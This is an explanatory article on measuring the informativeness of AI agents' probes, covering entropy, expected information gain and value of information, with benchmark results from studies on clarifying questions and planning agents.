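# Measuring whether an AI agent's information-gathering actions are informative

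## What makes an information-gathering action informative?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in steps: it chooses an action, reads the result, and chooses again. According to *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), agents differ from chatbots in that people give them whole multi-step tasks and the freedom to open files, run commands and use outside tools. Many of an agent's actions change nothing. The agent searches, reads a file, runs a test or asks the user a question because it does not yet know enough to proceed. Such an action is a probe, and what it returns is an observation. The agent's trajectory is the full record of actions and observations in one run.

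Agent trajectories have become long, and people read less and less of them as they run. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that in October 2026 its agents finished 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human intervention, up from 23% in March. Researchers also changed what they delegated during that period, so better models may explain only part of the rise. Agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, but as The Rundown AI points out, this figure measures activity and is weak evidence of output quality.

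An information-gathering action, or probe, is informative to the extent that its result can be expected to change the agent's belief about a target. The target is the unknown that the probe is meant to settle, such as which module of a program contains a bug. The belief is a probability distribution over the target's possible values. An agent that opens forty files may have narrowed down the bug's location or learned nothing, so the number of actions doesn't measure informativeness. Statisticians worked out the mathematics in the 1950s to help scientists choose experiments, and it applies to agents with little change. *Intelligent Information Gathering with LLMs and Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, 2026) applies it to language models that ask users questions, and the same method covers document retrieval and calls to other software.

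### Entropy and expected information gain

Suppose that a bug lies in exactly one of eight modules and that the agent has no reason to suspect any of them more than the others. Its belief gives each module a probability of 1/8. Entropy, the measure that Claude Shannon introduced in 1948, expresses the uncertainty in this belief as a single number:

H(θ) = −Σ p(θ) · log₂ p(θ)

Here θ is the target, and the sum runs over its possible values. If eight modules are equally likely, the entropy is 3 bits, matching the three yes-or-no answers needed to identify one of them by repeated halving. The entropy is zero when one module has probability 1.

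The agent now runs a probe x and receives an observation y. Bayes' rule turns the old belief (the prior) into a new one (the posterior). The realised information gain is the fall in entropy between them:

IG(x, y) = H(θ) − H(θ | x, y)

Before the probe runs, the agent does not know which y it will get. It can, however, work out the gain for each possible result and weight each gain by the probability of that result. This average is the expected information gain, or EIG:

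EIG(x) = Σ p(y | x) · IG(x, y)

The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed this quantity in 1956 as a criterion for choosing experiments when the purpose is, as *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration* puts it, "simply to gain knowledge". The formula does not include any decision that the knowledge might serve.

A test that exercises modules 1 to 4 together fails if the bug is among them. It is equally likely to pass or fail, and either result leaves four equally likely modules, or 2 bits of entropy, so the expected information gain (EIG) is 1 bit. A test of module 1 alone fails with probability 1/8. A failure locates the bug and gains all 3 bits. If the test passes, seven modules remain, with an entropy of 2.81 bits, and the gain is only 0.19 bits. The EIG is therefore (1/8 × 3) + (7/8 × 0.19), or 0.54 bits, about half that of the four-module test.

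Real tests can be wrong. If the even split gives a false result one time in ten, a failure leaves 90% of the probability on modules 1 to 4 and 10% on the rest. The entropy is then 2.47 bits, and by symmetry it is the same after a pass. The 10% error rate therefore reduces the EIG by nearly half, from 1 bit to 0.53 bits.

### Unpredictable results and informative results

Rereading a log file that has not changed since the agent last looked has an EIG of zero, because the agent can already predict exactly what it will read. Flipping a fair coin also has an EIG of zero. The result is as unpredictable as a two-outcome result can be, but it does not depend on which module is at fault.

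A second form of the EIG formula, which *Robust Bayesian Decision Making under Adversarial Uncertainty* (2026) credits to Houlsby and colleagues in 2011, brings out the difference:

EIG(x) = H(y | x) − Σ p(θ) · H(y | x, θ)

The first term is the uncertainty about the result. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew the answer to its question, which is noise. Only the difference between them is information about the target. Both forms of the formula give the same number.

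| Probe | Uncertainty about the result (bits) | Noise (bits) | EIG (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even split, reliable | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| One module, reliable | 0.54 | 0 | 0.54 |
| Even split, 10% errors | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Rereading an unchanged log | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin flip | 1 | 1 | 0 |

*Optimal experimental design* (2024) explains that expected information gain (EIG) is zero exactly when the result and the target are statistically independent. Surprise is therefore a poor sign that an agent is learning. A search engine that reorders its hits on every call, or a test that fails at random, will keep producing results that look new, even if those results are unrelated to the target.

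In Rainforth's example from the game of 20 Questions, a model has to identify a celebrity and already knows that the person is male and was born in the 20th century. Asking whether he is European has an estimated expected information gain (EIG) of 0.8 bits. Asking whether he was born in the 19th century has none, because an earlier answer already rules it out. Asking whether he prefers thrash metal or death metal has an estimated EIG of only 0.01 bits. The model is very uncertain of the answer, but knowing it would barely help distinguish Barack Obama from Rafael Nadal.

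Choosing questions by EIG rather than by unpredictability also produced higher success rates in guessing games. Rainforth and his co-workers compared a system that picks the question with the highest EIG with an otherwise identical version that picks the question whose answer is hardest to predict. When Mistral-Large guessed celebrities, the success rate was 91% with EIG and 68% with unpredictability. When GPT-4o guessed animals, the rates were closer, at 93% and 88%. The formula implies a small gap when the candidate questions are about equally noisy, because the noise term is then nearly the same for all of them and ranking them by unpredictability comes close to ranking them by EIG.

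### When a good probe lowers certainty

Although EIG is never negative, realised gain can be, because a particular result may raise entropy even when entropy falls on average over the possible results.

Suppose earlier work has narrowed the bug to two modules, A with a probability of 90% and B with 10%. The entropy of this belief is 0.47 bits. The agent runs a test that identifies the faulty module correctly 90% of the time, and the result points to B. Under Bayes' rule, the weight on A becomes 0.9 × 0.1 and the weight on B becomes 0.1 × 0.9. These are equal, so the belief moves to 50/50 and its entropy rises to 1 bit, a realised gain of −0.53 bits. If the bug is in B, this was an excellent test, because the probability of the true answer rose fivefold and the agent is no longer about to rewrite the wrong module. The gain is negative anyway because entropy measures how concentrated a belief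 is, not whether it is concentrated on the right answer.

A measure of belief change that does not penalise such corrections is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which *Reference posterior distributions* traces to a 1951 paper by Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler. For one observation it compares the posterior with the prior, value by value:

D(posterior ‖ prior) = Σ p(θ | x, y) · log₂ ( p(θ | x, y) / p(θ) )

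The KL divergence of the posterior from the prior is zero if the belief doesn't change and positive if it moves in any direction. Sandia Labs' *Learning from Experiments* interprets a large value as meaning that the data caused a large update. For the move from 90/10 to 50/50, the divergence is 0.74 bits.

If the same test had pointed to A, the belief in A would have risen to about 99%, with a realised gain of 0.37 bits and a divergence of only 0.10 bits. The two measures therefore rank the two possible results in opposite orders. Weighted by the results' probabilities, 0.82 for A and 0.18 for B, both measures average 0.21 bits. The averages always match because EIG equals the expected divergence from posterior to prior, and *Robust Expected Information Gain for Optimal Bayesian Experimental Design Using Ambiguity Sets* (2022) defines EIG this way. In the eight-module case the two measures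 also agree for every result, because the belief there starts out even.

Realised gains and divergences also differ when summed over a whole trajectory. Realised gains add up to the starting entropy minus the final entropy, so a loss of certainty and its later recovery cancel out. Divergences are never negative, so they can't cancel. A belief that moves from 90/10 to 50/50 and back has a total realised gain of zero but a total divergence of 1.27 bits, so scoring trajectories by divergence alone would credit the agent for wavering.

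Both measures are calculated only from the agent's beliefs, so they can show a gain even when the agent's conclusion is wrong. Suppose the bug is in a configuration file, which the agent never considered. The test of modules 1 to 4 passes, and the agent concludes that the bug must be in modules 5 to 8. Both measures show a gain of 1 bit, because they cover only the possibilities to which the agent assigned some probability.

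### Null results and hindsight

A search that finds nothing or a test that passes can still be informative, depending on what else could have happened. When the reliable even split passes, it clears four modules and provides exactly as much information as when it fails. If the agent tests modules one at a time and each test passes, each pass provides more information than the last because fewer modules remain: 0.19 bits for the first, 0.22 for the second, and a full bit for the seventh. Seven null results in a row locate the bug, since only one module is left that could contain it. Testing one by one is still slower, taking 4.4 tests on average, while successive halving always takes three.

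A null result carries little information when the probe would probably have found nothing even if its target were there. Suppose the test of module 1 catches a bug in that module only half the time. A pass then provides 0.03 bits instead of 0.19. When an agent searches a codebase for an error message and finds no match, the value of that result depends on whether the search used the right spelling and covered the right folder, so that it would have found the message if it existed.

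Hindsight can also make a poor choice look good. Suppose one agent facing the eight modules runs the even split and gains 1 bit, while another tests module 5 on a whim, finds the bug and gains 3 bits. The second agent gained more, but its test had an EIG of only 0.54 bits and would have gained almost nothing seven times in eight. An evaluator who rewards realised gain will teach agents to gamble. It is fairer to score each probe by its EIG under the belief the agent had when it chose the probe. If the beliefs are well calibrated, luck evens out over many probes and total realised gain comes close to total EIG. A persistent shortfall suggests that the agent or the evaluator expected too much of the probes.

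How informative a probe is depends on what the agent already believes. *Robust Expected Information Gain for Optimal Bayesian Experimental Design Using Ambiguity Sets* illustrates this with two medical tests, whose EIG depends on how probable the condition was beforehand. Similarly, the software test with a 10% error rate has an EIG of 0.53 bits for an agent undecided between two modules and 0.21 bits for one that is already 90% sure. One run leaves the undecided agent 90% sure, so a second run still has an EIG of 0.21 bits if the test's errors are independent from run to run. A second run of a perfectly reliable test has an EIG of zero because the first run already settles the question.

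"What was known" can mean what the agent believes or what its trajectory already contains. Suppose an agent runs a test whose result already appears in a file that it opened ten steps earlier and has since lost track of. The test was worth running given the agent's muddled belief, but it could add nothing to the trajectory. Both readings are valid, but the first assesses the quality of the agent's choice and the second assesses how well it retains what it has read, so an evaluator has to say which is at issue. Beliefs are also hard to obtain, since agents do not normally write down probabilities and someone has to estimate them.

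### Five ways to fail

When a probe contributes nothing, the remedy depends on the reason, and there are at least five.

A probe can be uninformative because it repeats an earlier one, as when the agent reruns a reliable test on unchanged code or asks the user a question they have already answered. The agent's beliefs already account for the result, so the expected information gain (EIG) is zero, even though the same probe may have been the best choice available the first time.

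An action may be uninformative because its result would be the same whichever hypothesis were true. If the agent checks that the program starts, and it would start whichever module held the bug, the check has zero expected information gain (EIG), and repeating it won't help. But a probe with zero EIG on its own can still be useful, because two probes can be informative together when neither is alone. Suppose the agent has a test suite that covers four of the eight modules, but doesn't know which four. Reading the suite's configuration shows which modules it covers, but not where the bug is. Running the suite without reading the configuration gives a pass or a fail that the agent can't interpret. Doing both gives 1 bit of information about the bug's location. Scoring each step separately from the initial belief would give both a score of zero.

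An action can reduce uncertainty about something irrelevant to the task. For example, an agent looking for a bug might look up who wrote each module. This could remove much of its uncertainty about authorship but none about the bug, unless some authors are known to be careless. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) allows for "nuisance parameters", which are unknowns that a model needs but that nobody wants to learn about for their own sake. EIG alone doesn't show whether the target is relevant. The evaluator has to choose the target first, and can record a large gain even after choosing the wrong one.

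The agent may have ignored the result. Suppose the even split clears modules 1 to 4, and the agent then edits module 2 anyway. The probe was sound and provided a full bit of information. A calculation made before the result arrived cannot detect the mistake, because the agent made it afterwards. Checking whether the agent changed its plan is not enough either, since a result that confirms the plan should not change it.

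Finally, the action may have used more resources than its result justified. If a bug is equally likely to be in either of two remaining modules, a six-hour integration run and a ten-second unit test may each have an EIG of exactly 1 bit. EIG doesn't account for the running time or the benefit of a right answer. The value of information measures that benefit as the expected improvement in the final decision from having the result, which can then be weighed against the resources the probe uses. If the agent would apply the same harmless patch to both modules whatever the result, neither test can improve the decision, so even the ten-second one isn't worth running.

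## When does reducing uncertainty fail to improve a decision?

A probe can reduce uncertainty and still have no value of information (VOI), for example when the agent would apply the same patch whatever the result. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer showed how to calculate VOI in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), and Ronald Howard developed it in a 1966 paper. In *Value of Information* (2026), Dong, Hu and colleagues apply it to language models that must decide whether to ask the user a question.

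### From beliefs to payoffs

Let U(θ, a) be the payoff, or utility, of action a when the target has the value θ. An agent that acts at once on its belief b can expect, at best,

V(b) = maxₐ Σ b(θ) · U(θ, a)

If the agent runs a probe x first, the observation y turns b into a new belief b_y, and the agent picks the best action under that belief. VOI is the average payoff of choosing after the result, minus the payoff of choosing now:

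VOI(x) = Σ p(y | x) · V(b_y) − V(b)

VOI has the same units as the payoffs, so an agent can compare it directly with the cost of the probe.

Suppose an agent has to decide whether to deploy a patch that is safe with probability 0.8. Deploying a safe patch gains 10, deploying an unsafe one loses 30, and holding the patch back yields 0. The expected value of deploying is (0.8 × 10) − (0.2 × 30) = 2, so without a test the agent should deploy. With perfect information it would deploy only safe patches, for an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8. Perfect information therefore adds 6, which is the most any test of the patch's safety can add.

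A test that is right 90% of the time adds 4.6 to the decision's expected value. The patch is safe and passes with probability 0.72, and is unsafe and passes with probability 0.02, so deploying after a pass contributes 7.2 − 0.6 = 6.6. Deploying after a failure would contribute 0.8 − 5.4 = −4.6, so the agent holds the patch back and gains 4.6 by avoiding that loss.

A test that is right 55% of the time does not improve the decision. With these payoffs, deploying is the better choice whenever the probability that the patch is safe is above 75%, and a failed test lowers that probability only from 80% to about 77%. The agent therefore deploys whether the test passes or fails. The test would improve the decision only if its accuracy exceeded about 57%.

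| Probe | EIG about safety (bits) | VOI |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect test | 0.72 | 6 |
| 90% accurate test | 0.36 | 4.6 |
| 55% accurate test | 0.005 | 0 |
| Author's identity | 0 | 0 |

The last row assumes that eight people are equally likely to have written the patch and all write equally safe code. Learning who wrote it therefore has no value for this decision, even though it provides 3 bits about authorship, more than four times as many as the perfect test provides about safety. Even when the bits are about safety, value isn't proportional to the number of bits. The 90% test provides half as many bits as the perfect test but about three quarters of the value.

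VOI also depends on the stakes, while EIG does not. If an unsafe deployment lost 40 instead of 30, deploying and holding would be equally good, and the 55% test would add 0.8 because the agent would choose between them based on its result. Repeating a test can also give it value. With the original payoffs, two independent failures of the 55% test lower the probability of safety to 73%, and the agent holds the patch back. Planning to run the test twice is therefore worth about 0.2, although running it once is worth nothing.

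*Prospective Interpretation Risk* (2026) covers a language model that can query another model before choosing how to word a message to it. A query may identify the receiver very well and still have no value, when the same message would be best for every receiver the sender considered possible.

Someone exploring an unfamiliar subject may not know what decision the reading will serve, and without a decision there are no payoffs to enter into the VOI formula. *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (2026) instead uses the probability that a model affirms that a piece of information is worth pursuing for a stated objective. These scores reflect each model's own priorities and are not comparable across models.

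### When more information is always better

Although VOI depends on payoffs, some sources of information are better than others for everyone. The statistician David Blackwell showed in papers of 1951 and 1953 that source A is at least as good as source B for every decision maker if and only if someone with A's results could imitate B by adding noise to them. For example, reversing the 90% test's result at random 44% of the time produces a test that is right 55% of the time, so nobody should prefer the 55% test at the same price, whatever their payoffs.

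Many pairs of tests have no such ranking. Suppose a strict test flags every unsafe patch but also 30% of safe ones, while a lenient test never flags a safe patch but misses half of the unsafe ones. With the payoffs above, the strict test adds 3.6 and the lenient test adds 3. If an unsafe deployment lost only 5, the agent would deploy even after the strict test flagged the patch. The strict test would then add nothing, and the lenient test would add 0.5. The strict test has the higher EIG in both cases (0.28 bits versus 0.27). A higher EIG therefore doesn't guarantee a better decision, although any probe with a positive EIG would help with some decision about its target.

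In the formula above, VOI is never negative. The statistician I. J. Good gave a well-known argument for this in 1967, for an ideal reasoner who updates beliefs by Bayes' rule and always takes the action with the highest expected payoff. The action that looked best before the probe is still available afterwards. Always sticking to it would leave the average payoff unchanged, and switching only when the result gives another action a higher expected payoff can't lower that average. Free information therefore does not hurt an ideal reasoner on average, though a particular result may mislead.

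Language models aren't ideal reasoners, so even a free test can leave them worse off. Suppose an agent believes that a test with 55% accuracy has 90% accuracy. If the patch fails the test, the agent concludes that it is only 31% likely to be safe and holds it back, when it should have deployed it. This mistake lowers the agent's true expected payoff from 2 to 1.7.

### When looking removes an option

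Good's argument also assumes that making an observation doesn't change the agent's options. This assumption can fail even for ordinary observations, since opening a message can send a read receipt and a one-off laboratory test can use up the only sample. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) tests whether language models notice when the assumption fails.

The experiment uses 60 short stories in which an agent may read records and then travel back in time once to change the past. Under one rule, reading only gives the agent information. Under the other, the "lock" rule, anything the agent has read stays true, so reading can prevent the agent from making the change it needs to make.

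In one story, a dance will take place only if the troupe's golden dragon head is on its van and the troupe goes to the right gate. There is a 30% chance that the head was already loaded, and the agent can go back and load it if it wasn't. A notice names the gate, and a photograph shows whether the head was left behind. Under the lock rule, seeing a photograph of the head still on its stand prevents the agent from loading it. An agent that reads only the notice is certain to succeed, but its chance falls to 30% if it looks at the photograph first.

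Half of the stories contain a trap like the photograph. Under the lock rule, DeepSeek Flash read the trap in 4% of episodes, Claude Haiku 5.5 in 28%, GPT-6 Luna in 39%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 56% and GPT-4o-mini in 72%. Optimal play would have succeeded in 91% of these episodes. Sonnet succeeded in 67% and GPT-4o-mini in 45%, though GPT-4o-mini also made other errors.

Haiku, Luna and Sonnet did not simply misunderstand the task. They played almost perfectly when reading a record gave them information and had no other effect. After reading a trap that blocked the change they needed, Haiku and Luna almost never attempted that change, and Sonnet usually acknowledged that its attempt would fail. In one reply, Haiku worked out that acting at once would succeed about 60% of the time and that an unfavourable record would make success impossible. It read the record anyway, which cut its chance of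 success to 30%.

When Zhang added a sentence to the rule reminding the models that reading can make some changes impossible, Haiku, Luna and Sonnet made between a third and a half fewer trap reads. Attaching the reminder to every record cut their trap-read rates to 3%, 6% and 1%, respectively. They still read the records they needed, so the reminder had not just made them read less. Neither version helped GPT-4o-mini. The stories are small and artificial, and rewording the lock rule changed the rates, so the rates do not predict how often an agent with ordinary tools would hurt its own chances of success by gathering information.

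### Clues that are worthless apart

The value of two probes can depend on combining them, just as the test suite and its configuration file were informative only together. Suppose another patch has the same payoffs but is safe if and only if exactly one of two settings is on (an exclusive-or). Each setting is independently on or off with equal probability, so the patch is safe with probability 0.5. Deploying it would lose 10 on average, so the agent holds it back.

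Reading either setting alone leaves the probability of safety at 0.5, so each has an expected information gain and a value of information of zero. Reading both removes the uncertainty about safety and is worth 0.5 × 10, or 5. Once the agent has read one setting, reading the other is worth the full 5.

When two settings improve a decision only if the agent knows both, an agent with a simple stopping rule, which stops as soon as no single probe is worthwhile on its own, will read neither. An evaluator who values each step as the agent takes it will give all the credit to whichever setting the agent reads second. The same difficulty arises with a bridge document, which matters only because it leads to another document.

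Clues can also duplicate each other. Either of two copies of the 90% test's report is worth 4.6 alone, but having both is still worth only 4.6.

### Asking for the facts that matter

*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) introduces Ask2Decide, a benchmark for measuring whether agents seek the facts that would change their decisions. Its 43 planning tasks cover areas such as routing, scheduling and staffing. The agent receives a short request and incomplete records. An operator, either a person or a language model, has the missing facts, such as a vehicle's early return time, but answers only questions about specific objects, so asking "any other constraints?" reveals nothing.

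The agent can ask questions and run optimisation software before it submits a plan. If the operator rejects the plan, the agent may revise it up to twice. A solver scores each plan against the true conditions. The best plan has a loss of 0, and a plan that nobody could carry out has a loss of 1. Any other plan's loss is the fraction by which it falls short of the best one, capped at 1.

The solver also calculates how much each hidden fact h matters, using a quantity called minimax regret:

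Δ(h) = minₓ max{loss of x without h, loss of x with h}

Here x is a plan. The regret is the smallest worst-case loss that the agent can guarantee without knowing whether h holds. Regret uses the worst case and VOI uses an average, so the two numbers generally differ. If a single plan is best whether or not h holds, the regret and the VOI of learning h are both zero, whatever the probability of h. Otherwise the regret is positive, and so is the VOI as long as both cases are possible.

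A fact can affect the outcome without affecting the decision. In a task about blending candy, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the highest achievable profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but doesn't change the best blend, so not knowing it causes no regret once the agent knows the other facts. The true price of maltose does change the best blend, and not knowing it causes a regret of 0.093.

To test whether agents could tell relevant facts from irrelevant ones, Tang and colleagues included "twins", which have the same form as a relevant fact but concern another object and leave the best plan unchanged. In a task about door-to-door rides, for example, the early return of vehicle 1 is relevant, and its twin is the early return of vehicle 2. The 43 tasks contain 235 hidden facts, of which 131 are relevant and 95 are twins.

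The solver computes each fact's regret twice, because the value of a fact depends on what else the agent knows. It computes standalone regret assuming the agent knows only the records, and conditional regret assuming the agent knows every other hidden fact. In the ride task, the unwritten rule that no ride may exceed 25 minutes has a standalone regret of 0 but a conditional regret of 0.141, because the rule affects the best plan only in combination with the other facts. Vehicle 1's early return has a standalone regret of 0.353 but a conditional regret of only 0.007. An evaluator who tested each fact only against the original records would wrongly dismiss the ride limit.

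Tang and colleagues ran four models on all the tasks. The columns for facts learned count everything the operator disclosed before the initial plan.

| Model | Questions per task | Relevant facts learned | Twins learned | Initial plans impossible to carry out | Initial loss | Loss when told every fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 52% | 41% | 58% | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 39% | 32% | 79% | 0.80 | 0.06 |
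| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 43% | 38% | 81% | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 3% | 0% | 98% | 0.98 | 0.17 |

The three models that regularly asked questions learned 39–52% of the relevant facts and 32–41% of their irrelevant twins, so they had only a weak preference for facts that mattered. Operators sometimes volunteered facts, but the gap is similar, at 5 to 12 percentage points, when counting only facts that an agent's question targeted. The preference disappeared on a group of 17 larger tasks, where GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task and learned 37% of the relevant facts and 39% of the twins.

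Each model attempted each task only once, and the estimates are imprecise. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the 95% interval runs from 42% to 63% for relevant facts and from 30% to 53% for twins. The effect of the missing information is much clearer. Every model's loss was at least 0.56 higher when it had to ask for facts than when it received them all at the start.

Success after revision is a poor measure of how well an agent asked questions, because a rejection also gives the agent information. The three models that asked regularly started with losses between 0.60 and 0.82, and after up to two revisions their losses had fallen to between 0.42 and 0.45. GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost no questions, but its loss still fell from 0.98 to 0.62.

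The operator's behaviour also affects the scores. In 79 sessions on 22 of the tasks, 19 people played the operator for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. After a wrong plan, 43% of their replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of replies from an ordinary simulated operator. Initial plans were impossible to carry out in 33% of episodes with people and 48% with the simulator. For final plans, the rates were 7.6% with people and 6.1% with the simulator. The simulator made the agent look worse at planning from its first questions and slightly better at recovering.

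Tang and colleagues then calibrated a simulated operator on the human sessions and used it for the results in the table. This operator withheld the correcting fact in 48% of replies. On 24 tasks, DeepSeek's initial plan was impossible to carry out 16 times with this operator and 14 times with the ordinary one. When either operator supplied all the facts in its first message, the plan was impossible only once or twice. The difficulty of finding out what matters therefore does not depend on which simulator answers.

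### Estimating VOI with a language model

Ask2Decide's solver has access to the true problem, but an agent in the middle of a task has to estimate what an answer would be worth. In the method of Dong and colleagues, the language model supplies the quantities that the VOI formula needs:

1. The model assigns a probability to each possible user intent, such as each disease in a diagnosis task.
2. It proposes several questions with a limited set of answers and predicts how the user would answer under each intent.
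3. It re-estimates the probabilities after each imagined answer, which gives the expected payoff of the best action after asking.
4. The agent asks the question with the highest VOI after subtracting a fixed cost per question. If no question is worth its cost, it acts.

Dong and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing animals, diagnosing diseases, choosing flights and shopping online. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The alternatives included asking a fixed number of questions and asking until the model's confidence reached a threshold.

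In one comparison, the stakes affected how many questions the agent asked. The reward was 1 for a correct animal guess and 10 for a correct diagnosis, with a penalty of 0.05 per question. In the animal game, the value-of-information (VOI) method stopped after eight questions with the right answer, although the model's confidence was 55%. A 90% confidence threshold would have required 17 questions. In the medical case, the model reached 90% confidence in a wrong diagnosis after nine questions. Another question still had an estimated VOI of 0.70, so the agent continued, and by the thirteenth question it had changed its diagnosis.

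The method did worse when the penalty for each question was larger. With Gemini on the guessing tasks, it beat the best tuned alternative by 0.34 to 1.36 points at penalties of up to 0.05 per question. At a penalty of 0.10, it scored 1.38 and the best tuned alternative scored 2.28. At 0.20, it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked scored 0. An accurate value-of-information (VOI) calculation would not, on average, do worse than never asking, so the likely cause is error in the model's probabilities. Dong and colleagues found the models reasonably well calibrated at guessing animals but less so at diagnosis.

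*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a system for handling intents that are too varied to list in advance. REVOIR writes a small set of guesses about what the user wants and weights each by how well it fits the conversation. It then simulates answers to possible questions, drafts a response to each answer and estimates how well that response would serve each guessed intent. It asks a question only if the expected result, after costs, is better than acting now. The paper uses "VoI" for the expected payoff after an answer, so the payoff of acting at once must be subtracted to get the VOI defined above.

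A variant of REVOIR that chose questions by EIG allowed a direct comparison of the two measures. On a dataset of ambiguous questions, with GPT-5.4-mini as the model, this variant and a method that asked until entropy was low enough came close to REVOIR's accuracy, but they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. Resolving more of the uncertainty about what users meant did little to improve the answers.

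In a simulated household where the agent had to respect hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of those preferences when its prompt included examples of other users. A model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also did about six percentage points better than an agent that always asked. However, REVOIR asked all its questions before planning, whereas the other agents mixed questions with actions, so these results do not show that extra answers did harm.

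An agent can also gather information by acting, if the user can correct its mistakes. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues allowed corrections in the question-answering task, REVOIR with Llama-3.1-8B needed fewer clarifications in total, counting both questions and corrections, while every other method needed more. Giving GPT-5.4-mini more reasoning effort without an explicit VOI calculation did not have this effect. Above the "low" setting, it asked for very few clarifications even when they could have helped.

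These experiments used simulated users, but human annotators agreed with the simulator on whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, so it would miss the value of the exclusive-or clues.

### The cost of human attention

A question takes up the user's time, and the three research groups that account for this do so differently. Dong and colleagues apply the same penalty to every question. In REVOIR's question-answering experiments, a message had no penalty if it stayed within a word budget. Beyond that, the penalty rose steadily, reaching 1, the value of a perfect answer, at twice the budget. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) considers several agents that share one person, and it separately penalizes interrupting the person, the time spent answering and each period that an unfinished task waits.

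When several agents put questions to the same person, the value of answering one question depends on which other questions are pending. In an example from Wang and colleagues, task A is urgent, but its agent has a 75% chance of finding the missing detail in existing records. Task B is less urgent, and its agent has only a 10% chance. If these are the only two tasks, answering A first gives the lower expected cost, 6.100 against 6.135. Adding task C, which only the person can resolve, makes it better to answer B first, with an expected cost of 7.360 against 7.650. This is because A's agent will probably find the detail itself while the person deals with B, which leaves the person free for C. Therefore, no score calculated for each task separately can always put the questions in the right order.

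Wang and colleagues calculate a price for each pair of tasks, which is the extra cost of having the two tasks share one person instead of having one each. If both tasks need only an answer from that person, the price is the lower of their waiting costs multiplied by the expected wait. For example, if a manager is available half the time, the expected wait is 2 periods, so two tasks with waiting costs of 4 and 1 per period have a price of 1 × 2, or 2.

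In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, a policy based on these prices cost an average of 0.07% more than the optimum. A policy that ignored competition for the person's attention cost 1.24% more, and three simple rules for when to ask cost between 31% and 59% more. Competition mattered more as the number of tasks grew. With 48 tasks, the pairwise policy cost 12.1% less than the policy that ignored competition.

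The advantage was less consistent when language-model agents carried out procurement tasks. When searching the records was expensive, the two policies cost the same if the person was always available, but the pairwise policy saved 11.2% on average if the person was available only a quarter of the time. That average comes from only ten sets of tasks, and the standard deviation was 27.2%.

Even after accounting for the human's attention, a good agent may ask sooner when it has other work to do. In one of Wang and colleagues' single-agent cases, an agent with nothing else to do should search the records first and ask only if the search fails, which leads to a human answer half the time. If the same agent has one unit of independent work, it should ask immediately and work while waiting, which raises the probability of a human answer to 75%. An evaluator who marked agents down for each question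 would penalise the agent in the second case for making the better choice.

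## How can information gain be estimated for a language model?

Calculating the expected information gain (EIG) of a probe requires a probability for each possible value of the target, and the probability of each observation if that value were true. The eight-module example supplied both. We can't read either directly from a language model, and the probabilities it assigns to words change with the wording of the prompt. An evaluator therefore has to construct a probability distribution to represent the model's beliefs, and different ways of constructing it give different values for the EIG.

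### Building a belief

If there are only a few possible answers, all known in advance, the evaluator can list them. Pedrozo, Soares and de Oliveira (2026), in *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?*, had models identify one of the world's 40 most populous cities by asking yes-or-no questions. The belief starts with equal weight on every city, so its entropy is log₂ 40, or 5.32 bits. After each answer, another model removes the cities that the answer rules out. Going from 40 cities to 10 gains 2 bits.

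Most targets have no such list, so the model can name some possibilities itself, and the system discards those that contradict earlier answers. Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, applied this to a game of guessing animals. Their model listed 20 animals, checked each against every earlier answer and replaced the ones that failed. They gave the remaining animals equal weight. Weighting them by the model's own output probabilities led to clearly worse questions, apparently because those probabilities favour some animals for reasons unrelated to the game. A sample of 20 was large enough to be useful, because the questions selected with it narrowed down a separate list of 500 animals faster than questions the model chose unaided.

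A more direct method, used by Dong and colleagues, is to ask the model for probabilities. The model re-estimates them after each imagined answer, so the new probabilities may not follow from the old ones by Bayes' rule.

When a computer can represent the hypotheses, running code can replace a model's judgment of how a question would divide them. In a second experiment by Kobalczyk and colleagues, the hypotheses were candidate programs that might do what a user wanted, and the questions were test cases. Running a test on every candidate showed how it would divide them. After four tests, the models wrote correct code more often when the tests were chosen by EIG than when the model had simply proposed them, although the advantage was smaller for stronger models.

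### BED-LLM step by step

BED-LLM is the system behind the 20 Questions results of Rainforth and his co-workers. It samples hypotheses and uses the model's probabilities only for the answers. As Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, describe it, the system repeats five steps for each question:

1. The model writes a varied list of about 15 hypotheses that fit the answers so far. It writes them together because separate requests keep returning the same few famous names.
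2. The system checks each hypothesis against every earlier answer and drops it if the model gives that answer a probability below 0.2. It keeps hypotheses from the previous turn that still fit, tries again if too few remain, and gives the survivors equal weight.
3. The model sees the survivors and proposes 15 questions that would divide them.
4. For each question and hypothesis, the system reads the probability of each answer from the model's output probabilities and estimates the EIG.
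5. The system asks the question with the highest EIG and adds the answer to the history.

With N hypotheses θₙ, the estimate in step 4 is

EIG(x) ≈ H( (1/N) Σ p(y | θₙ, x) ) − (1/N) Σ H( p(y | θₙ, x) )

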